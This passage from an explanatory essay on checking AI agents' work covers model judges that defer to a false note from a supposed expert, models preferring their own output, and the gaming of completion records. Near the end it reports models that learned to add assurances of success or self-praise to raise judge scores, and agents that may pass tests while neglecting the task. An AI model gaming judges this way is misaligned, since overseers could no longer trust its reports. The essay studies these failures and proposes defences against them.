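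Under MCP, a server has to acknowledge a request to cancel a task but doesn't have to stop the work, so the task may still finish. When the task is a refund, the final record has to come from the payment system, not from the request to cancel.

### When a model has to judge

Many tasks have no executable test. A program can check that a report exists and that its links work, but not whether its argument is sound. A person can judge the argument, or the project can use another model to do so, often with tools to open files and run commands.

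*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) tested how easily such a judge gives up a correct verdict. Four models judged agents' work on five sets of tasks, with access to the full record and the finished environment. The researchers took the majority of three verdicts. They then added a note, with no evidence, that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion, and repeated the process.

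It overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case the agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but deferred to the supposed expert and failed the work. The two Claude judges reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it in 67% and 75% of their harmful changes. Smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking too soon.

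The Claude judges changed correct verdicts somewhat more often in runs where they took more steps to investigate, while the other two models did so less often. Both correlations were weak, and harder cases may need more steps. The problem was smaller on tasks with executable tests than on some of the others, but the researchers didn't measure how checkable each task was.

A note claiming that a fault was present influenced the judge far more than one asking it to check for the fault, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". Notes saying that the work had failed usually did more damage than notes saying that it had succeeded. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, the only set built around repairing reported bugs, where false assurances of success did more harm. False assurances of success are also the more dangerous error for a completion signal. The remedies tested reduced the problem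 but did not remove it, and they also made judges ignore some notes that would have corrected a wrong verdict.

Brown and colleagues attributed their notes to a reviewer, not to the agent that did the work. An agent's confident work report may have a similar effect, but this is an inference, because even the judges that received no note could read the agent's own claims.

A model may also be biased towards its own work. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Brown and colleagues found a possible sign of the same bias. On the two sets of tasks where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had done the work, it changed correct verdicts less often than Claude Opus 4.7 did. A model's review of its own work may therefore add little.

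These findings suggest some precautions, though nobody has tested them together. The judge should be a different model from the worker, and it should reach a verdict before it receives the worker's summary or anyone else's opinion. Its instructions should have it check each requirement and shouldn't hint at the answer. A judge's "pass" shouldn't have the same status as passing tests, so the record should label the result as a judgment and name the model that made it. A program can then require a person's approval where a mistake would have serious consequences.

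### Cost and pressure on the record

A developer could probably read a one-line fix faster than they could write the list of requirements for it. If a project already has CI, most of the other fields take little work, because the service already has the information and only needs to keep it. Most of the effort goes into deciding in advance what would count as finished. A model can help with that, but not reliably. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, Veritas produced a verifier for each of 11 airline tasks but for none of 47 banking tasks.

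This suggests using the full record when nobody will review the work closely or when other agents will build on it. It makes less sense for a draft the user is about to read.

A widely used record would also become a target. It is informative only if it's hard to produce without finishing the work, and training could reward agents for producing it in other ways. Yang and colleagues cite two cases in which models learned to add text that a judge rewarded. One model, trained to simulate tool output, began adding assurances of success, which raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate. Another appended comments calling its own answers helpful or perfect, until its developers added a rule against it. Persuasion alone doesn't always work. In another experiment they cite, a fixed persuasive reply with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

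Neither trick would change the results in the example record, because the agent doesn't write them. But the agent could still learn to satisfy the 55 tests and neglect everything else in the request. An owner can watch for this by checking a random sample of accepted work with other tests that the agent has never had access to. If more of the sample fails over time while the acceptance rate doesn't fall, the agents are getting better at passing the checks but not at the work.
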